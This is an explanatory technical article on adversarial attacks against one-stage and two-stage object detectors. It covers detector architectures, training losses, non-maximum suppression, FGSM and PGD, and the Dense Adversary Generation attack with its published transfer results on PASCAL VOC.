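# Adversarial attacks on one-stage and two-stage object detectors

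## How object detectors work and what it means to attack one

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a rectangular box, a class label such as "dog" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Autonomous vehicles, surveillance systems and medical imaging software use detectors. Like other neural networks, detectors are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker computes changes to the input that are meant to make the output wrong. These changes are often too slight for a person to notice. An attack can make a detector miss a pedestrian, mislabel a stop sign, or report a car on an empty road.

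Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, review more than thirty attacks on object detectors. Some target the class labels, while others target the boxes or the step that removes duplicate boxes. Some spread faint noise over the whole image, while others are confined to a patch that a person could print and wear. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, argued that the attacks of their day worked in similar ways, through the same training losses and shared layers.

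### One pass: SSD and YOLO

A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The detector in *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) first resizes its input, so a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high becomes 300 × 300. The backbone, the feature-extracting layers that all later parts of the detector share, then turns the image into feature maps. These are grids whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing one area of the image. SSD borrows its backbone from VGG-16, an image-classification network, and adds layers that make the grid coarser step by step. It makes predictions from six of these grids, using the fine ones for small objects and the coarse ones for large objects.

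Each grid cell carries four or six anchors, preset reference boxes of different shapes that Liu and colleagues call "default boxes". The head, meaning the layers after the backbone that produce scores and coordinates, consists of small filters. For every anchor, these filters output one score per class, including a "background" class, and four offsets that shift and resize the anchor. A photograph of one dog yields 8,732 candidate boxes, nearly all of which cover background. SSD discards boxes that score below 0.01, removes duplicates within each class, and keeps the 200 highest-scoring boxes. The head adds comparatively little computation, as Liu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the network's running time to the VGG-16 layers that feed it.

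YOLO, the other well-known one-stage family, began with far fewer boxes. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box has a confidence value, which training pushes towards the intersection over union (IoU) of that box and the true one. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Where a cell holds no object, the target is zero. Each cell also predicts class probabilities on the assumption that it does hold an object, and the final score is the product:

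$$\Pr(\text{class}\mid\text{object}) \times \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

Some detectors score a candidate box by multiplying its class probabilities by its objectness, the predicted probability that the box contains any object. An attacker can therefore erase the box by driving objectness to zero, whatever the class probabilities are. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) gives objectness its own output. It predicts at three grid sizes with three anchors per cell. On COCO, a standard dataset with 80 classes, each anchor yields 85 numbers: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. The class outputs are independent yes-or-no predictions, so one box can be labelled both "woman" and "person".

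### Two stages: Faster R-CNN

A two-stage detector first proposes regions and then classifies and refines them. The standard example is Faster R-CNN, which Ren, He and colleagues introduced in 2015. Its VGG-16 backbone reduces the full-size photograph to a grid of roughly 60 × 40 positions. Each position has nine anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 20,000. A small region proposal network (RPN) slides over the grid and outputs an objectness score and four offsets for each anchor. The score rates whether the anchor contains an object, without identifying the object's class. Duplicate removal leaves about 2,000 proposals, and at test time the best 300 or so go on to the second stage.

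Ren and colleagues tested how much that ranking matters by switching off parts of the RPN and measuring accuracy as mean average precision (mAP, explained below). Accuracy was 55.1% with the 100 top-ranked proposals and 44.6% with 100 picked at random, but 1,000 random proposals brought it back to 55.8%. So the scores matter most when few proposals get through, which is how people usually run the detector. Removing the offsets, so that the raw anchors served as proposals, lowered accuracy less, from 56.8% to 52.1% with 300 proposals.

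The second stage is an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It needs a fixed-size input, but proposals vary in size, so region pooling lays a 7 × 7 grid over the part of the feature map that the proposal covers and keeps the largest value in each grid cell. For a proposal that spans 21 × 14 positions, each cell covers a 3 × 2 block. Further layers turn the pooled features into a probability for each class and for background, and into four new offsets for each class. Together, the two stages therefore adjust the dog's box twice and score its contents twice. Both stages use the same feature map, so noise that corrupts the map reaches both.

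### Detectors without anchors

A later design, *FCOS* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2019), uses neither anchors nor proposals. For each location on the feature map, it predicts the distances to the four sides of the object's box and a "centre-ness" score between 0 and 1. According to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), this score expresses how far the location is from the object's centre. FCOS works on five grids, whose cells are 8 pixels apart on the finest and 128 pixels apart on the coarsest, according to *LipSSD* (2026).

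*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that passes the backbone's features through a transformer, an architecture in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other. DETR has a fixed number of learned vectors called "object queries", each of which produces one box and either a class label or the label "no object". Training pairs each true object with exactly one query, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error in class and box, and penalises any other query that also predicts the object, so DETR needs no separate step to remove duplicates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DINO*, brought back something like anchors by starting each query as a box with a centre, width and height, which successive layers refine. They also found that DETR-style training does not always prevent duplicates. In one of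 their images, a model without their fix detected the same boy three times. The fix adds two noisy copies of each true box during training, one close and one further off, and trains the model to output "no object" for the further one.

### What training minimises

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For detectors the loss is a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{loc}} \;\;(+\; L_{\text{obj}} \text{ where the detector has an objectness output})$$

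The training code must match candidate boxes to objects before it computes the loss. SSD counts an anchor as positive if its IoU with an object's true box is above 0.5 or if it is the best match for that box. The RPN is stricter, counting anchors as positive above 0.7 and negative below 0.3, and it leaves most of those in between out of the loss.

The classification loss penalises a low probability for the right class. In SSD's version, where $\hat p_i(c_i)$ is the probability that box $i$ gives its true class and $\hat p_i(0)$ the probability of background,

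$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{positives}} \log \hat p_i(c_i) \;-\sum_{i \in \text{negatives}} \log \hat p_i(0)$$

The localisation loss compares the four predicted offsets $t_i$ with the offsets $t_i^*$ that would have landed on the true box. For an anchor centred at $x_a$ with width $w_a$, the horizontal offset is $t_x = (x - x_a)/w_a$ and the width offset is $t_w = \log(w/w_a)$; the vertical ones follow the same pattern. Then

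$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i \in \text{positives}} \; \sum_{j \in \{x,y,w,h\}} s\big(t_i^j - t_i^{*j}\big), \qquad s(z) = \begin{cases} 0.5z^2 & |z|<1 \\ |z|-0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function $s$, called smooth L1, grows in a straight line for large errors, so a few wild boxes cannot dominate training. The objectness loss, finally, is the usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction $\hat o_i$ whose true answer $o_i$ is 1 or 0:

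$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i} \big[\, o_i \log \hat o_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-\hat o_i) \,\big]$$

YOLOv3 has an objectness loss term, but SSD uses a background class instead. Faster R-CNN has four loss terms: objectness and localisation in the RPN, and classification and localisation in the second stage. The original YOLO used squared errors throughout. It multiplied the coordinate errors by 5 and halved the confidence errors of empty boxes, because the many empty cells otherwise outweighed the few with objects. SSD handles the same imbalance by training on at most three negatives for each positive.

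### Two boxes and one dog

None of these losses includes the last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), which runs only when the detector is in use. For each class, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

Suppose the dog's true box runs from 300 to 400 pixels across the photograph and is 100 pixels high. Two candidates share its top and bottom edges. Candidate A runs from 310 to 410 and scores 0.90 for "dog"; candidate B runs from 330 to 430 and scores 0.80. They share a strip 80 pixels wide, so

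$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{80 \times 100}{10{,}000 + 10{,}000 - 8{,}000} = \frac{8{,}000}{12{,}000} \approx 0.67$$

SSD's limit is 0.45, so it keeps A and discards B. In this example, the user sees only boxes that score above 0.6, the cut-off that Liu and colleagues used for their example pictures. The table shows how small changes to the two candidates affect the output.

| Change | What NMS keeps | What the user sees |
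|---|---|---|
| None | A | One dog, IoU 0.82 with the true box |
| A's dog score drops to 0.75 | B | One dog, IoU 0.54 with the true box |
| A becomes "cat" at 0.90 | A as cat, B as dog | A cat and a dog |
| B moves 20 pixels right | A and B | Two dogs, the second at IoU 0.33 |
| Both dog scores drop below 0.6 | The higher of the two | No dog |

The second row shows the usual way an attack falls short: it removes the best box, but NMS then keeps the next-best one. The result in the third row occurs because NMS runs separately for each class, so a "cat" box cannot delete a "dog" box. In the fourth row, no score has changed, but the shift lowers the IoU of A and B to 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, just under the limit. For an anchor 100 pixels wide, this shift equals a change of 0.2 in one offset.

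### Computing a perturbation

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to raise it. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, \theta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

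and $y$ stands for the true boxes and labels. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and Zhang and Wang use a budget of 8 in their main illustrations, about 3% of the range. Some papers limit the total squared change instead, which allows large changes to a few pixels.

The simplest solver is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, meaning how fast the loss rises as that value rises, and moves each value by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

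$$x' = \Pi\big(x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,\theta,y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ clips the result back to legal pixel values. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the best possible step, and the loss would rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Faint noise can have a large effect because this sum runs over so many values. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 of them. If the average absolute gradient is only 0.00001 per unit of pixel value, the sum is 2.7, and a budget of $\epsilon = 8$ raises the loss by 21.6. A rise of just 5 in $-\log \hat p$ takes a probability from 0.9 to 0.006.

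Real losses bend, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,\theta,y))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ clips each value both to the legal range and to within $\epsilon$ of the original. With a budget of 8, a pixel that began at 120 can wander anywhere between 112 and 128. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget. (The name says "descent" because the method comes from minimisation; here it climbs.)

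For a detector, $L$ can be the full training loss or any one of its terms, and the attacks in the literature differ mostly in which they use. Ren and colleagues note that a common way of training Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, ignores how the second-stage loss depends on the proposals' coordinates. An attacker who reuses that training code presumably gets a gradient that reflects changes in the features under a proposal but not changes in the proposal's position.

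### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradient, and therefore its weights. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge, but can send images to the target and observe the boxes it returns, or compute a perturbation on one or more surrogate models and hope that it transfers to the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

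An untargeted attack accepts any error. A targeted attack wants a particular wrong answer, and can maximise the difference

$$L(x+\delta,\theta,y) - L(x+\delta,\theta,y_{\text{target}})$$

which pushes the output away from the truth and towards the chosen label. The line between the two is blurrier for detectors than it sounds. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, count making an object disappear as a targeted attack, with background as the target. Winter and colleagues mostly keep "targeted" for attacks that change a label.

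Attacks also differ in their outcome. In a vanishing attack, the detector misses objects, typically because the attacker has lowered the objectness or class scores of the boxes around them. A mislabelling attack changes an object's predicted class but leaves its box roughly in place. A fabrication attack produces boxes where there are no objects, for instance by raising objectness scores on background. A shifting attack moves or resizes boxes without changing their labels. Many attacks maximise the training loss without aiming for a particular mixture of these errors, and Winter and colleagues classify them as "random output". Rarer attacks aim to slow the detector by flooding NMS with fabricated boxes.

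### A harder target, or an easier one?

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so an attack only has to change that answer. The argument that detectors are harder to fool is that the situation in the second row of the table is repeated across many boxes. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) note that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes typically overlap an object. If one fails, NMS selects another, so an attack must defeat all of them at once to erase the object. Training adds to this redundancy, since Liu and colleagues deliberately match every sufficiently overlapping anchor to an object so that SSD can give high scores to several boxes. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 still recognised stop signs altered to fool classifiers. Those alterations had never been aimed at a detector, which weakens the evidence,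 but the result does show that an attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector.

Other properties of detectors make them easier to attack. The thousands of candidate boxes are not independent, because they come from one backbone and neighbouring boxes use much the same features. An attacker can add up the losses of all the boxes and get the gradient of the sum in one backward pass. A detector also has more components to attack. Faster R-CNN has four losses, while a classifier has one, and an object that fails to reach the best 300 proposals is lost before the second stage. Some attacks need to change only one box. Fabrication needs one background box to score too high, and the "two dogs" error needed one box to shift by 20 pixels.

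Redundancy also varies between designs. The original YOLO predicts 98 boxes for the whole image, and DETR's training discourages a second box on the same object. The argument based on the number of boxes applies most strongly to SSD and the RPN, and mainly to vanishing attacks.

### Scoring the damage

Most papers report the fall in mean average precision (mAP) under attack. To compute mAP, evaluators rank each class's detections across the test set by confidence. A detection is correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold and no higher-ranked detection has already been matched to that object. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

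A detector's score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. The older convention, from the PASCAL VOC dataset, is a threshold of 0.5, while COCO averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Redmon and Farhadi report that YOLOv3 scores 57.9 on the first measure and 33.0 on the second, and that RetinaNet, another one-stage detector, scores 59.1 and 39.1. The gap between the two detectors grows from about one point to about six when the measure requires tighter boxes. An attack that only shifts boxes slightly can therefore look harmless on the first measure and serious on the second. In the table's second row, the dog's box dropped from an IoU of 0.82 to 0.54, which would not count as damage at a threshold of 0.5. Papers also differ in what they call these measures. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the average over classes at one threshold and reserve "mAP" for the average over thresholds.

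mAP has an odder property, which Redmon and Farhadi complained about at some length: within each class, only the ranking counts. Imagine an attack that halves every score. Three dogs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 now stand at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. A user with a cut-off of 0.6 sees no dogs, yet the order of the list is unchanged, and mAP with it (SSD's benchmark cut-off, remember, is 0.01). The reverse can happen as well. Fabricated boxes that all rank below the true detections cost nothing in mAP, however cluttered the screen.

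"Attack success rate" avoids this by fixing a cut-off and counting failures, which is why it is popular in papers on printed patches. But researchers have to choose the cut-off, so Wu and colleagues report both kinds of measure. Researchers also have to define success. A vanishing attack may count as successful if an object has no box above the cut-off, and a targeted mislabelling attack if the object carries the chosen label. Success may be counted per object, image or video frame. Nguyen and colleagues compared four earlier evaluations of attacks on detectors. Three used mAP, and the fourth used success rate and the share of objects missed. The datasets ranged from VOC to a proprietary video. Winter and colleagues respond with separate measures for box errors and label errors. Most published results have no such breakdown, and a 90% success rate in one paper cannot be ranked against a 40-point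 fall in mAP in another.

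## Attacks on the class labels of candidate boxes

To make a detector label a dog as something else, an attacker has to change the predicted class of all the candidate boxes around it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated this as one optimisation problem. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), adds up the loss from a simple classifier attack over all the boxes and follows the gradient of the total. They built it for Faster R-CNN and for semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class label. DAG needs only a list of "targets", the things the network classifies, which are candidate boxes in detection and pixels in segmentation. It would be an ordinary attack on a classifier if the whole image were its only target.

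### The loss and the algorithm

Let $f_c(x, t_n)$ be the network's score for class $c$ on target $t_n$ in image $x$. These are raw scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $l_n$ is the target's true class and $l'_n$ a wrong class that the attacker has chosen, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ f_{l_n}(x,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x,t_n) \big]$$

DAG minimises a loss that is low when the wrong classes outscore the true ones, whereas FGSM and PGD raise the training loss. For each image, DAG randomly assigns each class one wrong class, so every box on a dog gets the same wrong label, such as "cat". This presumably helps because overlapping boxes use much the same features, and pulling one box towards "cat" and its neighbour towards "bus" could make their gradients conflict.

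Each iteration starts by running the network on the current image $x_m$ and finding the active targets, those that it still classifies correctly:

$$\mathcal{T}_m = \{\, t_n : \arg\max_c f_c(x_m,t_n) = l_n \,\}$$

DAG then adds up the gradients over the active targets only, and rescales the result so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5:

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \big[ \nabla_x f_{l'_n}(x_m,t_n) - \nabla_x f_{l_n}(x_m,t_n) \big], \qquad x_{m+1} = x_m + \frac{0.5}{\lVert r_m \rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

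The loop ends when no target is active or after 150 iterations (200 for segmentation). The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps, and the attack then clips the image to the valid range of 0 to 255.

Unlike PGD, DAG keeps the gradient's proportions, so most pixel values move by much less than 0.5 in a step. DAG also has no perturbation budget. Only the limit of 150 steps caps the total change to a pixel value, at 75, and most runs stop long before reaching that limit.

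### One step with two boxes

Suppose two proposals overlap the dog and the relabelling maps "dog" to "cat". Box 1 scores 4 for dog and 1 for cat. Box 2 scores 2 for dog and 1.5 for cat. The loss is $(4-1)+(2-1.5)=3.5$, and both boxes are active because dog scores higher than cat in each.

This example uses an image with only three pixel values to keep the arithmetic short. The first two rows of the table give invented gradients, which measure how fast the cat score minus the dog score increases as each pixel value increases.

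| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Box 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Step (sum × 0.5/2.0) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the scores respond linearly, the cat score rises relative to the dog score by $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.38$ in box 1 and by $1.2 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.63$ in box 2. Dog's lead falls from 3 to 2.62 in box 1 and from 0.5 to −0.13 in box 2, so the network now labels box 2 "cat". The loss over both boxes is 2.49.

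The sum no longer includes box 2, so the next step uses only the first row of the table, rescaled to changes of 0.5, −0.25 and 0.125. Pixel 2 had been increasing because of box 2 and now decreases. The dog label's lead in box 1 falls by 0.525, whereas repeating the first step would have reduced it by 0.38.

Without this rule, the attack could keep lowering the loss by pushing box 2 further toward "cat". Leads of 3 in box 1 and −4 in box 2 would give a loss of −1, but the detector would still report the dog in box 1. DAG recomputes the active set at every iteration, so a box that flips back to "dog" is added back to the sum.

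Because DAG uses raw scores, it gives both boxes equal weight until one flips, and it then drops that box. The standard classification loss, $-\log \hat p$, would weight them unequally. If dog and cat were the only classes, the probability of dog would be 0.95 in box 1 and 0.62 in box 2. The gradient of $-\log \hat p$ multiplies each box's row by one minus that probability, which gives weights of about 0.05 and 0.38. Box 2, which was already close to flipping, would count about eight times as much as box 1, and its weight would keep growing after it flipped.

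### Proposals that move

The loop guarantees at best that the network misclassifies the targets on its list. This is enough in segmentation, because the targets are pixels and their positions don't change. In Faster R-CNN, the RPN also processes the perturbed image and may output a different set of proposals. The second stage may then classify these new proposals correctly, even though it misclassifies every proposal on the attacker's list.

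Xie and colleagues dealt with this by attacking far more proposals than the detector normally uses. The RPN removes duplicate proposals with NMS, normally at an IoU threshold of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.90 while computing the perturbation increased the average number of proposals per image from around 300 to around 3,000.

Two boxes of the same size, 100 pixels wide and at the same height, have an IoU of 0.70 when they are offset horizontally by about 18 pixels, and 0.90 when the offset is about 5 pixels. With the higher threshold, any new proposal on the dog is therefore likely to lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked. Faster R-CNN's feature map has one position for roughly every 16 pixels, so two proposals 5 pixels apart pool nearly the same features, and an error in one should usually carry over to the other.

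DAG attacks only those of the 3,000 proposals whose IoU with a true object is above 0.1 and whose probability for that object's class is also above 0.1. This IoU threshold is much lower than the 0.5 or 0.7 that detectors use in training, so DAG also attacks boxes that cover only a corner of the dog. It leaves out proposals on background, so it does not deliberately try to fabricate objects.

To test whether denser proposals strengthen the attack, Xie and colleagues varied the NMS threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 and attacked two versions of Faster R-CNN with perturbations computed on one of them. The accuracy of both fell as the threshold rose, but the attack converged more slowly because it had to change the labels of more boxes. An alternative is to generate new proposals with the RPN at each step. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) gives a formula for DAG that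 takes its proposals from the current, perturbed image, though Chow, Liu and colleagues still raised the threshold to 0.90.

### Results on PASCAL VOC

The main test used four publicly available versions of Faster R-CNN and the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 object classes. Two versions had a VGG-16 backbone and two had ZFNet, a smaller and older classification network. In each pair, one was trained only on VOC 2007 images and the other on VOC images from 2007 and 2012.

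DAG reduced the mAP of the VGG detector trained on 2007 images from 69.14 to 5.92, and that of the VGG detector trained on the larger set from 72.07 to 3.36. The mAP of the ZFNet detectors fell from 58.70 to 3.61 with the 2007 images and from 61.07 to 1.95 with the larger set. Xie and colleagues concluded that networks with more training data are often more sensitive to the attack. Both pairs of detectors fit this pattern, but two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

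As a control, Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation and added the result to the same image. Shuffling keeps the values of the pixel changes but destroys their arrangement. The VGG detector's mAP under shuffled noise, averaged over three shuffles, was 68.68, less than half a point below its score on clean images. The damage therefore comes almost entirely from the pattern of the noise rather than its size.

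For the two detectors trained on 2007 images, DAG needed an average of 41 iterations with VGG and 47 with ZFNet, and under 1% of images still had active targets at the iteration limit. The perturbations for the VGG detector were small, with an average root mean square change per pixel, over the three colour channels together, of 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 on the 0-to-255 scale. An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so a change of less than 0.5 is rounded away, and an attacker who saved the image would lose many of the changes.

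Two other groups reproduced the main result with their own versions of Faster R-CNN. Chow and colleagues measured a drop from 67.37 to 3.56. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) measured a drop from 70 to 5.

The iteration counts reported by Xie and colleagues only partly support their claim that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, arguably because there are so many more possible boxes than pixels. The attack took 47 iterations on the ZFNet detector and 32 on a segmentation network built on AlexNet, another early classification network, but with VGG it took 41 on the detector and 54 on the segmentation network.

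### Transfer between detectors

DAG is a white-box attack, but Xie and colleagues also tested each perturbation on other networks. Two of these were versions of R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with a much deeper backbone, ResNet. The table gives the mAP of each detector. In the row and column names, "07" and "07+12" are the years of the training images.

| Perturbation from | ZF 07 | ZF 07+12 | VGG 07 | VGG 07+12 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
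|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZF 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 | 75.87 |
| ZF 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 | 74.79 |
| VGG 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |
| ZF 07+12 plus VGG 07+12 | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 63.93 | 67.25 |
| The same sum, shuffled | 58.51 | 61.09 | 68.68 | 71.78 | 76.23 | 77.71 |

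Perturbations transfer strongly between detectors with the same backbone. A perturbation computed on the ZFNet detector trained on 2007 images lowers the other ZFNet detector's score from 61.07 to 22.15. The same perturbation has almost no effect on the VGG detector trained on the same 2007 images, whose score falls from 69.14 to 66.01. Perturbations computed on VGG have equally little effect on ZFNet. Transfer between the two VGG detectors is weaker than between the two ZFNet detectors, with the 2007 VGG perturbation leaving the other VGG detector at 48.05.

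The larger training set contains the smaller one, so some of the transfer within a backbone could come from shared training images. Xie and colleagues tested this with ZFNet detectors trained on separate sets of images, one from 2007 and one from 2012, and most of the effect remained. Perturbations from the 2007 detector lowered the 2012 detector's score from 56.03 to 25.40, and perturbations from the 2012 detector lowered the 2007 detector's score from 58.70 to 30.41.

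Sharing a backbone even matters more than sharing a task for how well noise transfers. On 687 images with segmentation labels, Xie and colleagues added noise from the VGG detector to the input of a VGG segmentation network. This lowered the network's mean IoU between predicted and true regions from 54.87 to 43.06. Noise from the segmentation network lowered the VGG detector's mAP from 68.88 to 56.33. On the same images, noise from the VGG detector lowered the ZFNet detector's mAP by only about two points, although both networks do the same task.

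This is good evidence that much of the perturbation acts on the backbone's features, since a segmentation network has no RPN and no boxes. It is weaker evidence about why, because the experiment does not separate the effect of a shared design from that of shared starting weights. Chow and colleagues note that detector backbones often start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, so two VGG networks may share both.

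Later tests also show that DAG perturbations don't always transfer well between detectors with the same backbone. Chow and colleagues computed the perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone and tried them on two SSD detectors with the same backbone. The mean average precision (mAP) fell from 76.11 to 75.15 for SSD with 300 × 300 inputs, and from 79.83 to 78.38 with 512 × 512 inputs. Wei and colleagues also found a small drop on SSD, from 68 to 64.

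Resizing accounts for some of this failure. Chow and colleagues computed DAG noise for Faster R-CNN at 600 × 600 pixels, then shrank the images to 300 × 300 and ran the same detector on them. Its mAP was 62.89, against 65.33 for clean images of that size. Shrinking alone removed nearly all the damage, so the result for the smaller SSD may be weak evidence about the weaknesses that the two designs share. At 500 × 500, though, the noise still reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 68.00 to 46.58, while the SSD with inputs of about that size lost less than two points, so something other than resizing must also protect it.

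### Adding perturbations together

If noise for ZFNet barely affects VGG, and the reverse, an attacker can add the two and hope to fool both. Xie and colleagues put the idea in terms of two networks $A$ and $B$ with perturbations $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$f^A(x + r_A + r_B) \approx f^A(x + r_A), \qquad f^B(x + r_A + r_B) \approx f^B(x + r_B)$$

The table shows that the ZFNet and VGG perturbations are each almost as effective when added together as they are alone. Their sum leaves the ZFNet detector at 2.13, compared with 1.95 under its own perturbation alone, and the VGG detector at 4.28, compared with 3.36.

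The gain against R-FCN needs a different explanation, because neither perturbation was made for that detector. The two perturbations lower the score of the ResNet-50 version by 4.1 and 5.9 points separately, and by 12.5 points when added together, which is slightly more than the sum of the separate drops. Each perturbation seems to have a small component that works on a backbone it was not made for, and these components add up. The extra noise alone does not explain the gain, because the summed perturbation lowers the score by less than 0.2 points when it is shuffled.

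In their largest combination, Xie and colleagues added perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation networks. This lowered the accuracy of R-FCN with ResNet-101, a two-stage detector, from 80.20 to 64.52, while the most effective of the four perturbations alone lowered it only to 73.86. The test used only 110 images, because the others had appeared in some network's training data. The sum also had an advantage because it was larger than any single perturbation, and a fairer test would scale all of them to the same size. Even so, an attacker with no access to the target can lower its accuracy by about 16 points using four publicly available networks, two of which don't produce boxes.

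### What the loss leaves out

DAG's loss uses only class scores, with no terms for box coordinates or the RPN's objectness scores. The RPN may therefore still propose a region containing a dog while the second stage classifies it as a cat. On a typical image, an attacked detector would probably produce mislabelled boxes more often than no boxes at all. mAP does not distinguish between these outcomes, since a dog labelled "cat" counts as both a missed dog and a false cat detection.

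An attack on class labels can also move the boxes. Faster R-CNN's second stage predicts separate box offsets for each class, so changing a label from "dog" to "cat" also switches the box to the cat offsets. Noise in the features shared by classification and box regression can also change the coordinates. Zhang and Wang found that attacking the classification loss alone made the boxes less accurate. DAG doesn't control either effect, so an attacker who wants to shift a box by 20 pixels and keep its label needs a different loss.

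DAG also does not look for the smallest perturbation that works. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, describe it as a form of greedy algorithm that accumulates gradients until it meets its stopping rule. A step that helped flip one box stays in the image even if later steps make it unnecessary. Their own attack treats every pixel's misclassification as a constraint and minimises the largest pixel change. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it fooled every segmentation network they tried with an average maximum change of less than 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. They tested only segmentation, but the criticism applies equally to detection, so the size of a DAG perturbation is an upper limit on the size an attacker needs.

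DAG is also slow. Every iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the detector, and the number of iterations varies a lot between images. In examples from Wei and colleagues, a picture of a cat took one iteration and a picture of a motorbike took 81, by which point the noise was plainly visible. They measured an average of 9.3 seconds per image. At that speed, attacking every frame of a 25-frame-per-second video would take almost four minutes for each second of footage. This slowness was one reason they developed UEA, which trains a network to produce the noise in one pass and adds a loss on the backbone's features to DAG's loss. Chow and colleagues measured 8.0 seconds per image for DAG on their equipment, compared with 0.14 seconds for detection alone. Faster hardware shortens these times, but an attack that needs dozens of passes still takes dozens of times as long as detection.

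### Targets in other detectors

The loss in Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) requires only a list of targets with class scores, so it can be used on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. Xie and colleagues took the targets from a region proposal network, and Chow and colleagues conclude that DAG applies directly only to two-stage detectors. However, Zhang and Wang had already run it on the one-stage detectors SSD and YOLO a year earlier.

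In SSD, anchors can replace proposals, so $f_c(x, t_n)$ is the score for class $c$ at anchor $t_n$. A natural choice of targets is the anchors that SSD would match to an object during training. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) uses a closely related attack that increases the classification loss summed over matched and background boxes.

Attacks on SSD mostly avoid the problem of moving proposals. SSD's anchors have fixed positions regardless of the image's content, so the attacker knows in advance which anchors the detector will score. The predicted offsets can still change, however, and the box from an anchor that the attack did not target can shift onto the object and be classified correctly.

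Large objects match more anchors than small ones, so they can dominate a loss summed over boxes. DAG limits this by removing each box from the sum once its label changes. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), which generates attacks on SSD for adversarial training, instead computes a loss for each object and clips it to a common scale.

YOLOv3 can give one box several labels, so raising the "cat" score above the "dog" score may leave both labels in place. To remove the "dog" label, the attacker also has to push its score below the cut-off. DAG's loss does not include the objectness output.

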